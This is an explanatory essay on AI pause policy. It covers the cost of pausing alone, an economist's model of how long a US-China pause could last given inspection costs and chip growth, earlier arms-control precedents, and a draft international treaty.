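A company or government that slows AI development alone may fall behind its rivals. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said its September pause hurt its competitive position, and that the company wants common standards so that careful companies aren't put at a disadvantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

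In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how long a leading country could pause by itself before losing its lead. In Gan's example, the rival starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. When the leader stops, the rival has less and less to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

A year of slower progress might be enough to finish some safety work, but Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate.

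Rival states have reached such agreements before. Gan points to the treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, and to the Montreal Protocol, under which nearly every country phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. An AI agreement would initially need only two main participants, and both would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, have drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricted large training runs and dangerous research but kept today's safe uses of AI.

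Either country could cheat, so in Gan's model an agreement to pause holds only if inspectors would discover a secret project early enough for the other side to respond. Catching one in time gets harder as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips. A rival that secretly resumed research at the start would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but after two years it would need less than six.

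As this warning time shrinks, both countries need more inspections to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the inspections stop being worth their cost after 18.9 months. Halving their cost extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. The inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration, so the exact months mean little, but the mechanism suggests that a lasting pause would have to limit the growth in chips as well as the training of models.

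In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends but doesn't predict, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, hold AI at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040, and then resume development. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Technology keeps advancing in the meantime. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy still roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work.
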